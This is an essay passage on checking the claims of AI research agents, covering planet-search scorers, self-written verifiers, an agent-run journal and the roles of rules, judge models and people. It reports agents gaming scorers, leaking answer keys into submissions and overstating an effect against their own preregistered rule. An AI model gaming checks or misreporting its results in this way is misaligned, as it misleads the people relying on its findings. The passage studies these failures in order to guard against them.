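An agent that searches for high-scoring results will also find weaknesses in the scorer, so the scorer needs controls before the search starts. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes an agent that looked for planets in data from TESS, a space telescope that records small dips in starlight. A separate program decided which dips counted as possible planets. The final version of this program accepted 47 of 60 known signals in one set of stars, 30 of 49 known planets in another, and none of 80 random fakes.

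None of the 80 fakes were accepted, but the true false-support rate could still be as high as 3.7%. Because planets are rare, even a rate that low could mean that most accepted signals are false. If one in a hundred proposed signals were real and the false-support rate were 3.7%, a signal that passed would have only an 18% chance of being real, even at the higher of the two acceptance rates for real signals.

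An agent also selects the signals it submits, so its false claims aren't random. One agent noticed that an earlier version of the program gave extra credit for stars with only one or two dips, and submitted 279 such signals. Ganesan rewrote the program four times, partly in response to such tricks. Random fakes test how the program handles noise, so a good set of negative controls should also include the tricks that agents have already found. One new candidate survived the final version, and Ganesan is careful not to call it a planet.

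In a later mode, the system writes its own verifier for a mathematical problem and tests it in three ways. A program runs the verifier on cases with known answers, a second agent tries to construct invalid solutions that the verifier would accept, and a third checks the final result without seeing the verifier. In three runs, each verifier was tested on 18 to 24 invalid solutions and rejected all of them. In the first run, the second agent found that the supposed record was out of date, which prevented the system from falsely claiming to have beaten it.

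These checks missed a reversed score in the next run. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible, and the record was 180. Because the agent had entered the scoring range backwards, the record scored 0.455 and a new record of 179 would have scored only 0.364. The known cases tested whether the verifier accepted valid solutions and rejected invalid ones, but not whether better solutions scored higher. Scoring two known solutions of different quality would have exposed the mistake. The mistake did no harm in this run because the search found nothing better than 180.

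A similar gap appears in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a set of studies that a Claude agent designed and ran. One study examined the wrong program for 384 readings while every automatic check passed. Each check tested whether all conditions contained the same program, and they all contained the same wrong one. No rule covered this fault. The agent found it by reading a sheet of results and noticing that one program's output was exactly what its tests were supposed to reject.

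### Reviewers that run the code

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, reports the largest test of agents as reviewers. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote studies with code and data and reviewed each other's work. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

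The journal's referees at first read only the text. In a test with 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions described the limitation. Their objections therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, about as low as the ratio for the auditor Luo and colleagues restricted to papers. The agent editing the journal wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The sample is small, and some of the repeated objections may have been fair if a disclosed weakness still undermined the result.

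All 21 text-only judge set-ups in the study also failed a basic negative control that used text with scrambled words. Many of the agents ran on the same families of models, so adding referees did not remove the blind spots they shared.

The criticisms became much more useful when a guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. A major criticism was about two and a half times as likely as a minor one to overturn the conclusion, but about half of the major ones did not, so a journal that rejected papers on the referees' word alone would have made many mistakes. These figures don't cover flaws that no referee raised, and a script can contain mistakes.

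When the referees stopped for lack of credits, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One verifier looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent inspected its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

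The agents were less reliable when they had to interpret a correct result. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. Rerunning the code would not reveal this error, because the numbers are right.

### When a rule, a model or a person should decide

If someone can write a test down before seeing the result, a fixed rule should decide whether the claim passes. Such tests include whether a number matches its source, whether an effect survives correction for all the attempts, and whether a gain exceeds the one in the null condition. Agents can't be trusted to apply these rules to themselves. In one run described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the agent's planned null controls, which used shuffled data and different random seeds, produced changes as large as the claimed effect. The agent presented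 the effect in the abstract anyway, ignoring a rule it had written in advance for this situation. After a reviewer caught the omission, the agent wrote that it had not established the effect. A program that applied the rule would have stopped the claim before anyone read it.

A judge model is better suited to looking for problems that no rule covers and to turning a vague suspicion into a test. It should have the code and logs as well as the paper, and preferably come from a different model family than the agent whose work it reviews. Where possible, a script should then check its objections. Its approval should count for little until someone has measured both of its error rates on claims like the ones it will judge, with flaws as subtle as real ones. The developers need to repeat the measurement whenever the instructions change, because one strict sentence in them made GPT-5.4 reject everything.

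A human reviewer is not necessarily a better checker than a model. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews now beat reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite a comparison of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. But a helpful review can still end in the wrong verdict, so human reviewers also need to be tested with claims known to be false. Ho and colleagues' expert labels, for example, do not show how accurately people can judge a proposal.

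People are most useful for decisions that determine what the test means. For the auxiliary loss, a program can compare the gain with the gain from scrambled labels, and a model can search the code for other differences between the two versions. A person should decide whether scrambled labels are a fair null condition and whether "improves entity tracking" describes what the experiment tested. Someone also has to choose how strict the checker should be, based on how much harm each kind of error would do. If acceptance only leads to another cheap training run, a lenient standard like CONFIRM's Screen may be good enough. If it leads to a clinical trial, rejecting half of the sound claims may be justified to keep out a few false ones.
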